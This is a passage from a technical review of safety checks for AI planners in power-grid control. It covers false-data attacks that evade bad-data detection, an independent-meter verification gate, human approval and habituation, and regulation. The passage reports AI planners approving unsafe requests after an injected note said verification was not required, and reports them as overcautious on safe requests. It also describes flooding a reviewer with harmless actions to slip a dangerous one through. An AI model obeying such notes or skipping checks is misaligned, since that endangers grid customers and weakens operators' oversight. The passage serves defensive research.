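All of these programs received correct inputs. Wrong inputs are worse, because even two flawless and completely different programs will give the same wrong answer. Sensors can also share a fault. *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (AIN, 2010) reports that technicians had rinsed an Airbus A320 without proper protection before it crashed off Perpignan in 2008, and that water froze in two of its angle-of-attack sensors at altitude. French investigators mainly blamed the pilots' improvised test procedures, which left the crew too busy to notice the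 jammed sensors. Comparing the two sensors would not have revealed the fault, because they were stuck at the same angle.

### How operators estimate the state of a grid

No control room measures everything. Local distribution grids, which deliver power to customers, lack meters at many points, so engineers fill the gaps with "pseudo-measurements" such as assumed loads, as *Graph Analysis to Fully Automate Fault Location Identification in Power Distribution Systems* (2025) explains. State estimation software then finds the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings and assumptions, giving more weight to the more accurate sources.

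Bad-data detection then tests how well the readings fit. On the three-bus grid, the true flows are 60 MW on line 1-3 and 30 MW on each of the other lines. Suppose the meter on line 1-3 is faulty and reads 45 MW. No level of demand produces flows of 45, 30 and 30 MW. The best fit is a demand of 75 MW, which would give 50, 25 and 25 MW, so every reading is 5 MW away from its fitted value. A common measure of the misfit is

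r = Σ ((reading − fitted value) / typical meter error)².

If each meter is typically accurate to 1 MW, r is 75. Ordinary errors would push r above 9.2 only 1% of the time, so the software raises an alarm.

Now suppose all three readings are a third too low, at 40, 20 and 20 MW. They fit a demand of 60 MW perfectly, so r is zero and the gate makes the mistake described at the start of this section.

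Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, point out that residual-based tests measure the distance between the readings and the nearest set of readings that the physics allows. False readings that the physics allows therefore look normal to any detector that relies on this distance, whatever its threshold, including detectors that use machine learning.

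Large, uncoordinated errors are easier to detect, but detecting them does not give operators a correct estimate. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, a regional grid coordinator's state estimator treated two lines as connected after they had gone out of service. Because of the mismatch with the measured flows, and because an engineer did not switch automatic operation back on, the estimator was effectively out of service for nearly four hours.

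The estimator and the digital twin also depend on records of what connects to what, and these are often wrong even without an attack. *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2025), based on work with the Texas utility Oncor, puts the accuracy of the utility's connection and phase records at about 80%. (Distribution lines usually carry power on three conductors, called phases, and many houses and small solar installations connect to only one.) Some records linked customers to transformers miles away or across a river.

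Storm repairs can cause such errors because crews working in a hurry may reconnect customers differently, and the records may not be updated. Li, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference*, identify construction work and poorly synchronised databases as other sources. They also find that errors tend to cluster in small areas while most records stay correct. According to *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018), up to 10% of phase labels are wrong or unknown in some distribution grids.

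### A test grid with a hidden true state

To measure how gates behave when their data is wrong, an experimenter needs accurate data that the gate can't access. Xia therefore built two models of a standard 123-bus distribution grid and added 26 solar installations with a total capacity of 8.13 MW. One model represents the real grid. The other is the operator's twin, which is based on records, load forecasts, a few control-room sensors and telemetry from the solar installations. Only the final scoring uses the first model directly.

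Solar output raises local voltage, so the operator sometimes caps that output. Each request is to relax the caps on two to five installations, and it is unsafe if granting it would push any voltage more than 5% above nominal. Xia deliberately made the 1,654 requests hard to judge. Granting any of the safe ones would bring the highest voltage to within one percentage point of the limit, and granting an unsafe one would exceed the limit by at most 1.5 points.

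The ordinary gate in this study estimates the grid's state, runs bad-data tests and simulates the request with a full AC power flow. When the data was sound, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones.

Xia then falsified the solar telemetry while keeping it consistent with the other readings. The simulated attacker controlled everything the installations reported through their vendors' cloud services, but could not alter the control-room sensors or customers' smart meters. Xia considers the cloud services exposed, citing a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors. Few other instruments cover the same parts of the grid, so the state estimate depends largely on the solar telemetry.

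Under this attack, the ordinary gate approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests. In one version of the attack, the bad-data statistic typically rose by 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to trigger an alarm. The bad-data tests were more useful when the attacker controlled only the installations that made the request. The gate then approved 39% of unsafe requests with the tests and 97% without them.

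The table compares several remedies. The figures for phase records come from requests where the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase.

| Gate | Unsafe approvals, false telemetry | Unsafe approvals, wrong phase records | False rejections, sound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| With a 0.5% voltage margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| With a 1% voltage margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
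| Asking the solar installations again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Comparing the estimate with smart meters | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Rechecking the limit with smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Rechecking the limit, then a small trial | 3% | 12% | 22% |

With a 1% margin, the check rejected every safe request, because all of them were within 1% of the limit. It still approved 22% of unsafe requests, because the attacker knew the margin and could choose values that just satisfied it. Asking the installations for fresh readings is almost useless against an attacker who also controls those readings.

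### Three rules for using independent evidence

The gate in the last row, which Xia calls evidence-independent verification, first requires the ordinary gate to approve. It then reads up to four smart meters, whose data does not pass through the solar vendors. Its unsafe-approval rate under false telemetry was 3.1% (95% confidence interval 1.3–7.3%).

The first rule is to recheck the safety claim itself instead of testing whether the estimate looks right. For every chosen meter j, the gate requires

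yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ.

Here yⱼ is the voltage the meter reads now, Δv̂ⱼ is the rise the twin predicts from the request, V_max is the voltage limit, and τ is an optional tolerance, which was zero in the main tests. Voltages are fractions of the nominal value, and the limit is 1.05.

Suppose the falsified estimate of the voltage at one point is 1.028, and the twin predicts a rise of 0.020. The ordinary gate calculates 1.048 and approves the request. A smart meter at the same point reads 1.033. The new gate adds the same rise to that reading, gets 1.053, and rejects the request.

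The meter and the estimate differ by only 0.005, roughly one and a half times the meter's typical error. A gate that checked only for suspicious disagreement would probably not have flagged it. This explains why comparing the estimate with the meters still let through 58% of unsafe requests, while using the same readings in the inequality let through only 3%.

The inequality also limits how wrong an approval can be. If the meter reads 0.003 too low and the twin underestimates the rise by 0.001, the voltage at that point can reach at most 1.054 after an approved request. This bound holds however badly an attacker has distorted the state estimate, but it covers only the points that the gate has metered and depends on the accuracy of the twin's predicted rise.

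In Xia's tests, a direct recheck worked much better than feeding the meter readings into the state estimator, which engineers might prefer because it is designed to combine evidence. With both methods tuned for the same false-rejection rate, the direct recheck approved 8% of unsafe requests and the estimator's gate approved 32%. The estimator combined the four accurate readings with many false ones, so the accurate readings typically moved the estimate only 16% of the way back to the truth.

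Giving all the solar telemetry much less weight brought the estimator's rate down to about 10%, but engineers would have to decide in advance which source to distrust. However, when only the requesting installations sent false data, the reweighted estimator approved unsafe requests at a rate 8 percentage points lower than the recheck did.

The second rule is to choose the meters by quantities that false data cannot shift. Xia's gate picks the points where it predicts the largest voltage rise, which depends mainly on the request and the network records. If it instead picked the points where the twin predicts the highest voltage, an attacker could keep the most dangerous point off the list by lowering the estimate there. Choosing that way increased unsafe approvals from 3% to 15%.

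The third rule is to try a small part of the action first. The gate relaxes the caps by a half or a quarter of the requested amount and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. If half the request should raise a meter's reading by 0.010 and the reading rises by 0.016, the twin is wrong about how the grid responds. A small constant error in the meter doesn't affect this comparison, because it cancels out when the change is calculated.

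The trial can reveal wrong records but cannot detect false telemetry on its own, because the grid then responds much as the twin predicts and only the starting voltage is wrong. A gate that relied on the trial alone approved 94% of unsafe requests under the attack. Because the trial carries out part of the action, it can also exceed a limit. This happened in 0.1% of the simulated trials with wrong phase records and in none with sound data. Some actions cannot be tried in part. On the three-bus grid, an operator could start 15 MW of Plan B's 30 MW of generation and watch the result, but could not partly open or close line 1-3.

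These protections add delay and reject some safe requests. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, so the method suits planned changes better than emergencies. The 22% false-rejection rate comes mostly from ordinary meter error on requests very close to the limit. For example, a safe request that would end at 1.048 fails if the meter reads 0.003 too high. The recheck rejected 56% of the safe requests that ended within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit, but only 1% of those that ended at least three quarters of a point below it. In normal operation, most requests are presumably further from the limit, so the recheck should reject far fewer safe ones.

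Using sixteen meters reduced unsafe approvals under attack to 0.2% but raised false rejections to 37%, because each additional meter is another chance for an error to block a safe request. More accurate meters would improve both rates.

### What the independent gate still misses

The attacks behind the 3.1% figure targeted the ordinary gate. Xia also simulated an attacker who knew exactly how each gate worked but not what readings its meters would return. During development, this exposed a serious flaw in the new gate. The starting voltage was independent of the attacker, but the gate's twin calculated the predicted rise partly from the output that the solar installations reported, so false reports could make the rise look smaller than it was. On fresh cases, attacks that used this flaw got 87% of unsafe requests past the gate.

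Xia fixed the flaw by calculating the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. After the fix, fitted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through. On the same cases, an attack chosen for the ordinary gate got 11% past the new gate, so 3.1% is not a safe estimate of the new gate's performance elsewhere. Most of the approved requests caused small violations. The gate approved 1.7% of requests that would exceed the limit by more than half a percentage point. But the attacker chose from a fixed set of 18 options for each case, and a more thorough search might have done better.

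Phase records can be wrong without any attack. If they place a solar installation on phase A when it feeds phase B, the twin predicts a voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Smart meters don't provide an independent check, because the records of which phase each meter measures can contain the same error. With these faulty records, the recheck reduced unsafe approvals from 42% to 28%, and adding the trial reduced them to 12%. The gate also rejected 30% of the safe requests, although Xia reasonably counts those rejections as correct warnings that the model is wrong.

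Smaller errors in other records also got past the gate. When a line's true impedance was 60% higher than recorded, it approved 10% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for the ordinary gate. Bad-data tests caught the largest errors, such as a wrong switch position, but the ordinary gate then rejected every safe request too, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the record.

Whether evidence counts as independent depends on what has gone wrong. If the records are wrong but nobody has tampered with the telemetry, querying the solar installations again is nearly as informative as reading smart meters. A designer has to trace every input to the gate back to its source, including the inputs to the gate's own predictions, and identify any single fault that could corrupt several of them. Xia's rates come from one simulated grid in steady state, so they are better evidence for these design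 rules than for how often a real gate would fail.

### Claude models as planners

The experiments so far sent the same requests to every gate, regardless of who or what proposed them. Xia also tested three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) as planners. They could use seven tools to run the state estimator and the twin, read up to twelve smart meters, try part of the action once, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate the request. Each model handled 50 cases per condition.

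The models did much better than Xia expected. Xia had predicted that they would fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, since their tools gave them the same estimate and twin. Without being told to follow the three rules, the models read smart meters in 89–100% of episodes, noticed readings above the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. Their decisions caused no violations in 174 attempts at unsafe requests under two kinds of false telemetry. A simple script that trusted the estimate carried out all of those requests.

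The tools probably contributed to this result, because they labelled each piece of data with its source and gave access to an independent source. A planner without access to smart meters could not have made the comparison. The models were also cautious when the data was correct, releasing only 68–76% of the solar output covered by safe requests, compared with 96% for the scripted planner combined with Xia's gate.

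The models' checking was easy to disrupt. In some episodes, the request contained a note, apparently from the company managing the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the requesting installations instead of where the twin predicted the largest rise. The note did not change Opus's behaviour in this way.

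Writing the three rules into the prompt did not reliably help. In 23 unsafe requests with wrong phase records, Haiku caused 4 violations without the rules and 1 with them, Sonnet caused 1 and 4, and Opus caused 0 and 2. These differences are small enough to be chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly caused 6 violations, because rules simple enough for a prompt are cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

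Xia then applied the independent gate to the decisions that the models had made without the rules. Across 330 decisions on unsafe requests, the models had caused eight violations, three after the note and five with wrong phase records. The gate removed seven and added none, though a gate that can only block actions could hardly add a violation unless its own trial went over the limit. The reduction is statistically significant for the three models together but not for any one of them. The attackers did not try to counter the models' own checks, so more determined attackers might have caused more violations.

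### Why making the check compulsory changed so little

In another experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. The models could submit a set of caps, and if the tool accepted them, it issued a token valid only for those caps. In the voluntary version, the simulated grid carried out whatever the model decided. In the compulsory version, the grid accepted only approvals with a matching token. The table gives the number of violations in 164 unsafe requests, which included the injected note, wrong phase records and some cases with sound data.

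| Planner | Check voluntary | Check compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 |
| Script that acts only on verified caps | 11 | 11 |
| Script that never uses the check | 72 | 0 |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases are consistent with chance. The earlier experiment, in which enforcing the gate removed seven violations out of eight, compared the gate with the models' own improvised checks, which were weaker and which the note could disrupt. In the later experiment, both versions used the same strong check. Haiku called it voluntarily in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them, so making it compulsory could change very little. The few voluntary approvals without a matching token caused no violations.

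Enforcement ensures that the check takes place, but it cannot make the check more accurate. It can matter a lot, as it did for the script that never used the check, but it prevented that script's 72 violations only by blocking everything the script proposed. For Haiku and Sonnet, requiring the check reduced the solar output released in safe cases by 5 and 2 percentage points, and neither difference was statistically significant. That is a small loss in exchange for protection in case a future model skips the check or a more persuasive note leads a planner to skip it.

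Reducing the remaining violations would require a better check. Nearly all of them involved wrong phase records and caps that the tool had approved, usually after the smaller of its two trial steps. The tool approved 135 sets of caps for the models after trying a quarter of the change, and 44 of them were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 119 it approved after trying half. A larger trial makes a wrong prediction easier to distinguish from meter noise, but the gate uses the smaller step when the larger one might push the voltage over the limit.

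## Human approval of plans and actions

An approval step keeps commands from reaching the equipment until an operator has reviewed and approved the proposal. It adds something no automatic check can, because the operator is the only authority on the intent. Operators add little to the physical checks, since they can't calculate line flows better than a solver, and false readings mislead them just as they mislead the planner and the gate.

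If the specification omits the rule about customers, Plan C passes every automatic check. An operator who knows what the instruction meant can still reject the plan within seconds of reading "disconnect 30 MW of customers", but might accept it if the 30 MW belongs to the factory with the interruptible contract.

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, had one participant handle seven emergencies on a simulated 118-bus grid, with and without advice from a neural network. The network recommended disconnecting customers too often and raising generation too rarely. Operators treat disconnection as a last resort, and the participant got through every scenario without it, although the logs recorded some limits still exceeded in three of them.

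### What the operator approves

An operator can approve a goal, a whole plan, each action, or only the exceptions that a gate escalates, and different errors go undetected in each case.

| The operator approves | Decisions in the three-bus job | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | One, before planning starts | Plan C, if the specification omits the customers |
| The whole plan | One, before the first command | A failure during execution, such as a generator that does not start |
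| Each action | Two, one before each command | A harmful combination of steps that look acceptable separately |
| Exceptions only | None, unless the gate raises a problem | Any plan that wrongly passes the gate, including Plan C |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common terms for three of these arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It describes in-the-loop approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that such approval becomes rubber-stamping when there are many decisions.

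Approving each action has another weakness, which is that the operator may lose sight of the plan. In Plan C, the second request is "open line 1-3", exactly what the operator asked for. Someone who takes over the desk between the two steps has no reason to refuse it. For planned switching, approving the whole plan is probably the best default, and GridOptions already has operators choose among complete day-long sequences. The system can then ask again if the plan changes or the grid doesn't respond as predicted. (It also has to ensure that the commands it sends are the ones the operator approved.)

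*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who work with agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

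### Growing used to saying yes

Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' work comes from software development, where reviewers may see many requests a week. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. It covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten submissions.

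Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The increase was smaller between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but the agents may instead have improved. All four of the main agents received updates during the study, and reviewers should approve better code more often and comment on it less. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which shows that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this doesn't distinguish habituation from better agents, since either would affect only reviews of the agents' code. Telling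 them apart would require an independent measure of how many faults the reviewers missed, which Yu and colleagues didn't have.

About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who said they reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference is small enough to be chance.

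Two of their results are worrying for infrastructure. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of seven types of action. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were also more likely to report this (70%, compared with 43% of those who did not). Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers recruited online who described their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the results give little reason to expect that warning operators about over-reliance will be enough.

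### Prompts that leave out the effects

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the screen shows only a command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that deleted, damaged or leaked files, or that could have done so. The user's review of requests contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

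One prompt asked for permission to run a routine-looking installation script, which could contain any code. The researchers also describe a standard build command that would read the user's private login key because of a malicious component, though nothing in the command's text would hint at this. Public reports show how approval fails, but they over-represent dramatic failures, so counts drawn from them can't show how often it fails in ordinary use.

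"Open line 1-3" has the same problem, since its safety depends on the current demand at bus 3. An operator with years of experience on that part of the grid may know this, but the prompt doesn't mention it.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent change files provisionally and having the user review the actual changes before they become permanent. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, the agents did as well as before and asked the user fewer questions.

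A grid operator can't open a real line provisionally. The nearest equivalent is to run the plan on the digital twin and show the operator the predicted changes. The prediction may be wrong, whereas Zhong and colleagues' users see changes that have already been made to the staged files. Their method can't undo some actions, such as an agent reading a secret key. Grid actions can also have irreversible effects, such as ruining a factory process by cutting its power.

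### Limited attention

More requests can make approval less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until reaching some number of reviews, C, and then gets worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Turan used a formula in which a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The catch rate then falls to 60% by the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. He applied the formula to 125 deliberately difficult actions that a coding agent might propose. An automatic guard scored each action for risk and sent the higher-scoring ones to the reviewer.

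| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two thirds, because harmless requests left the reviewer with less attention for dangerous ones. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one dangerous action behind many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the dangerous one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack only began to work at about 100 harmless actions.

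These results follow from the fatigue formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, and the actions were hard enough that the guard did poorly too. The miss rates are therefore not evidence of how reviewers would perform in a real control room. The general argument still holds if attention declines at all as workload rises, which is hard to doubt.

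Xia's independent gate blocked 22% of the safe requests in a deliberately difficult set. If each of those went to an operator, the extra work could make the operator less careful with unsafe requests. Designers can protect the operator's attention by making the gate more accurate or by combining ten small switching requests into one plan.

People also disagree about which actions need approval. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe while another labelled 45 safe. Real operators might disagree less, particularly about line limits, which are numerical. They might disagree more about whether a particular customer can tolerate an interruption, which is closer to the judgements in Turan's set.

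### What control-room experiments have found

Human approval could work better or worse in a control room than in a software project. Operators have formal training and procedures, and they usually make fewer approval decisions in a day. But they also face deadlines and alarms, and they can't restore an earlier version of the grid as developers can with code.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant group experiment, in which 47 people handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some received AI recommendations that included the procedure to follow and a specific control setting. They reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and reported a lower workload than those without AI. The plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups.

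The people with AI scored lower on situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing. The abstract reports an increase, but the comparison between the groups shows a decrease. Eye tracking showed that they focused more on the recommendation than on the written procedure. When many alarms arrived together, they found it hard to recover the plant and follow the recommended setting precisely. Their overall performance score was also lower, but it is hard to interpret because one definition in the paper bases it on recovery time, and they did better on that measure.

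These findings fit the worry that people stop checking for themselves, but the experiment could not test the most important part, whether people would notice and reject a bad recommendation. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's advice as optimal, so participants lost nothing by following it without thinking. A related experiment in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used 92 participants in four groups with different kinds of support. Most were chemical engineering students, so experienced operators might behave differently.

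The participant in Wenskovitch and colleagues' study did not approve the neural network's advice blindly. He trusted it less than the written procedures in most scenarios and was usually slower with it. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, partly because the tool identified places on the grid by bus number, while operators know them by substation name. Because the study had only one participant, it is useful for finding design faults but can't show how operators in general behave.

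It also shows that people can make mistakes after a check has succeeded. In one scenario, the participant found a solution that removed every violation in the study simulator. When he carried it out on the simulated control system, he left out a step he was confident he didn't need, and some violations remained.

The control-room experiments neither confirm nor contradict the software studies, because none of them gave operators a long series of good plans with an occasional bad one, which is when habituation should matter most. Other fields have the same gap. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

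Medicine offers evidence that trained professionals are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%.

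Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose measuring people's dependence on AI by planting mistakes in its advice and checking whether they notice. A control room could do this in its training simulator, for example by including a version of Plan C among fifty good plans. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. An audit would have to examine the plans themselves, because a good planner should also produce long runs of approvals.

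### Showing the consequence of an action

If the approval screen is part of the problem, a better one should help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who approved or refused requests from simulated office agents.

In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. The second step of Plan C has the same problem, because a reviewer cannot tell from "open line 1-3" that the previous step disconnected customers.

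The researchers compared four screens, with 20 people using each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 120 decisions of each kind per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
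| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and a single statement of what the action would do given the earlier steps. For the invoices, the statement was that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The screen didn't label the request a violation, so people still had to compare the statement with the restriction.

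Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence screen's unsafe-approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than the log's, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The data favour the consequence screen but are compatible with no benefit. The false-rejection rate rose from 8.3% on the simplest screen to 14.2% on the consequence screen. Part of the safety gain could therefore come from people rejecting more of everything, though unsafe approvals fell by far more than benign ones.

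Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The screen was no better than the log for violations that depended on a chain of several steps; volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either one. Real operators should know their subject much better than these volunteers, but half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than an operator who sees one bad plan a year.

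### When the summary is wrong

A consequence statement saves effort because the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the history. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary may cause the automation bias it is supposed to prevent. They did not test this, since all the summaries in the experiment were correct, and they call for a study in which some are deliberately wrong or incomplete. The results with radiologists suggest that the effect could be large.

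In their design, the summaries come from a monitor that records what the agent did, rather than from the agent's own account. When the researchers tested the monitor separately on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed 7 and reported the other 6 as undetermined. A reviewer would have seen no warning of the harmful consequence in the 7 missed cases. The monitor did much worse when it could not compare actions with the user's own restriction. Its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 38%, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for checking actions against that restriction.

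On a grid, a summary of a plan can be wrong because the digital twin is wrong. If the twin's records place a group of customers on the wrong line, the summary may show no disconnections for a plan that would cut off their power. An operator who would otherwise have checked the network diagram may then see no need to. The same problem can arise if the planner writes the summary, since it may describe the intended effect of its commands instead of their actual effect.

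Ordinary software should fill in the summary from the exact commands and the simulation results. Each statement should link to the readings and calculations behind it, so that the operator can check it with one click. The screen should mark any missing values as missing. Xia's tests suggest adding a direct reading from an independent meter wherever one exists, because when telemetry is false, links to it would only make a false summary look correct.

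Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases the monitor can't decide, along with a description of what is missing. In their tests, automatically blocking all such cases reduced the share of benign tasks completed to 77% when part of the activity log was unavailable. A person might have approved many of the blocked cases, for example after phoning a colleague.

### An approval screen for the three-bus grid

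An approval screen for Plan C could look like this. The meter ages are invented.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Goal, in the operator's own words | Take line 1-3 out for maintenance without cutting off any customer |
| Exact actions | 1. Disconnect 30 MW of customers at bus 3. 2. Open line 1-3. |
| Predicted effects | 30 MW of the 90 MW at bus 3 loses supply. Lines 1-2 and 2-3 end at 60 MW each. |
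| Limits nearest to being broken | Lines 1-2 and 2-3 end 10 MW below their 70 MW limit. Another 10 MW of demand at bus 3 would use this up. |
| Source and age of the data | Demand at bus 3: one control-room meter, 20 seconds old, no independent reading. Line ratings: engineering database, last reviewed in March. |
| How to undo the plan | Close line 1-3, then reconnect the customers. Not possible once the crew starts work on the line. |

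The goal and the first predicted effect are on the same screen, so it is easy to see that they contradict each other. The goal shown has to be the original instruction, because the faulty specification doesn't mention customers.

The operator can see from the nearest limits where a small error would matter. These would be hard to find in a list of every line on a real grid, so the screen should show the few smallest margins and let the operator open the rest. Showing when the margin will be smallest is also useful. Under Plan B, which has the same flows, the operator could see the evening forecast of 105 MW and ask for more generation at bus 3 before work begins.

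The data line is there because the operator may have information about a source that the software lacks, for example that a technician is replacing the meter that day. The source labels in Xia's experiment probably helped the Claude models in the same way.

Undoing a plan is often harder than reversing its last step. If the operator reconnects the customers while line 1-3 is still open, the other two lines carry 90 MW each. The software should therefore also simulate the undo sequence and show the time after which that sequence would no longer work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers in a survey what would justify greater autonomy for agents, more than half of the responses were requests for agents to be bounded, observable or reversible.

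Approval also works better when the operator can do more than accept or reject a plan. In an air traffic control example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lets the controller modify the recommendation, ask someone else to verify it, override it, or temporarily switch off the AI function and return to manual procedures. For Plan C, the most useful response is "use generation instead of disconnecting customers", which leads directly to Plan B, whereas a bare refusal would give the planner no information about what was wrong.

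No experiment has tested this whole screen with grid operators. The evidence for showing the goal and consequences comes from 80 volunteers doing office tasks. The other items are inferred from the ways plans and data go wrong.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely. Article 14(4)(b), which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines, adds that they must be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. This tendency, called automation bias, is the only psychological bias the Act names.

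The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A planner that controls protective switching could qualify, while one that only drafts maintenance schedules might not. An amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

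For infrastructure, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action beforehand. A system that an operator supervises and can intervene in could comply if the oversight is effective. The duty on automation bias is also rather weak, because it covers only awareness of the problem, and the developers who knew about incidents were no more careful than the others.

Official security guidance goes further in some respects, but it is not legally binding. In their December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners ask operators to build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. They warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load, and that people who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed and may lose the skill to run equipment manually. An operator who has lost that skill is also less able to judge the AI planner's plans.

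The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It lists misinterpretation of human intent as a common risk. The agencies also want to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on approval and told organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses.

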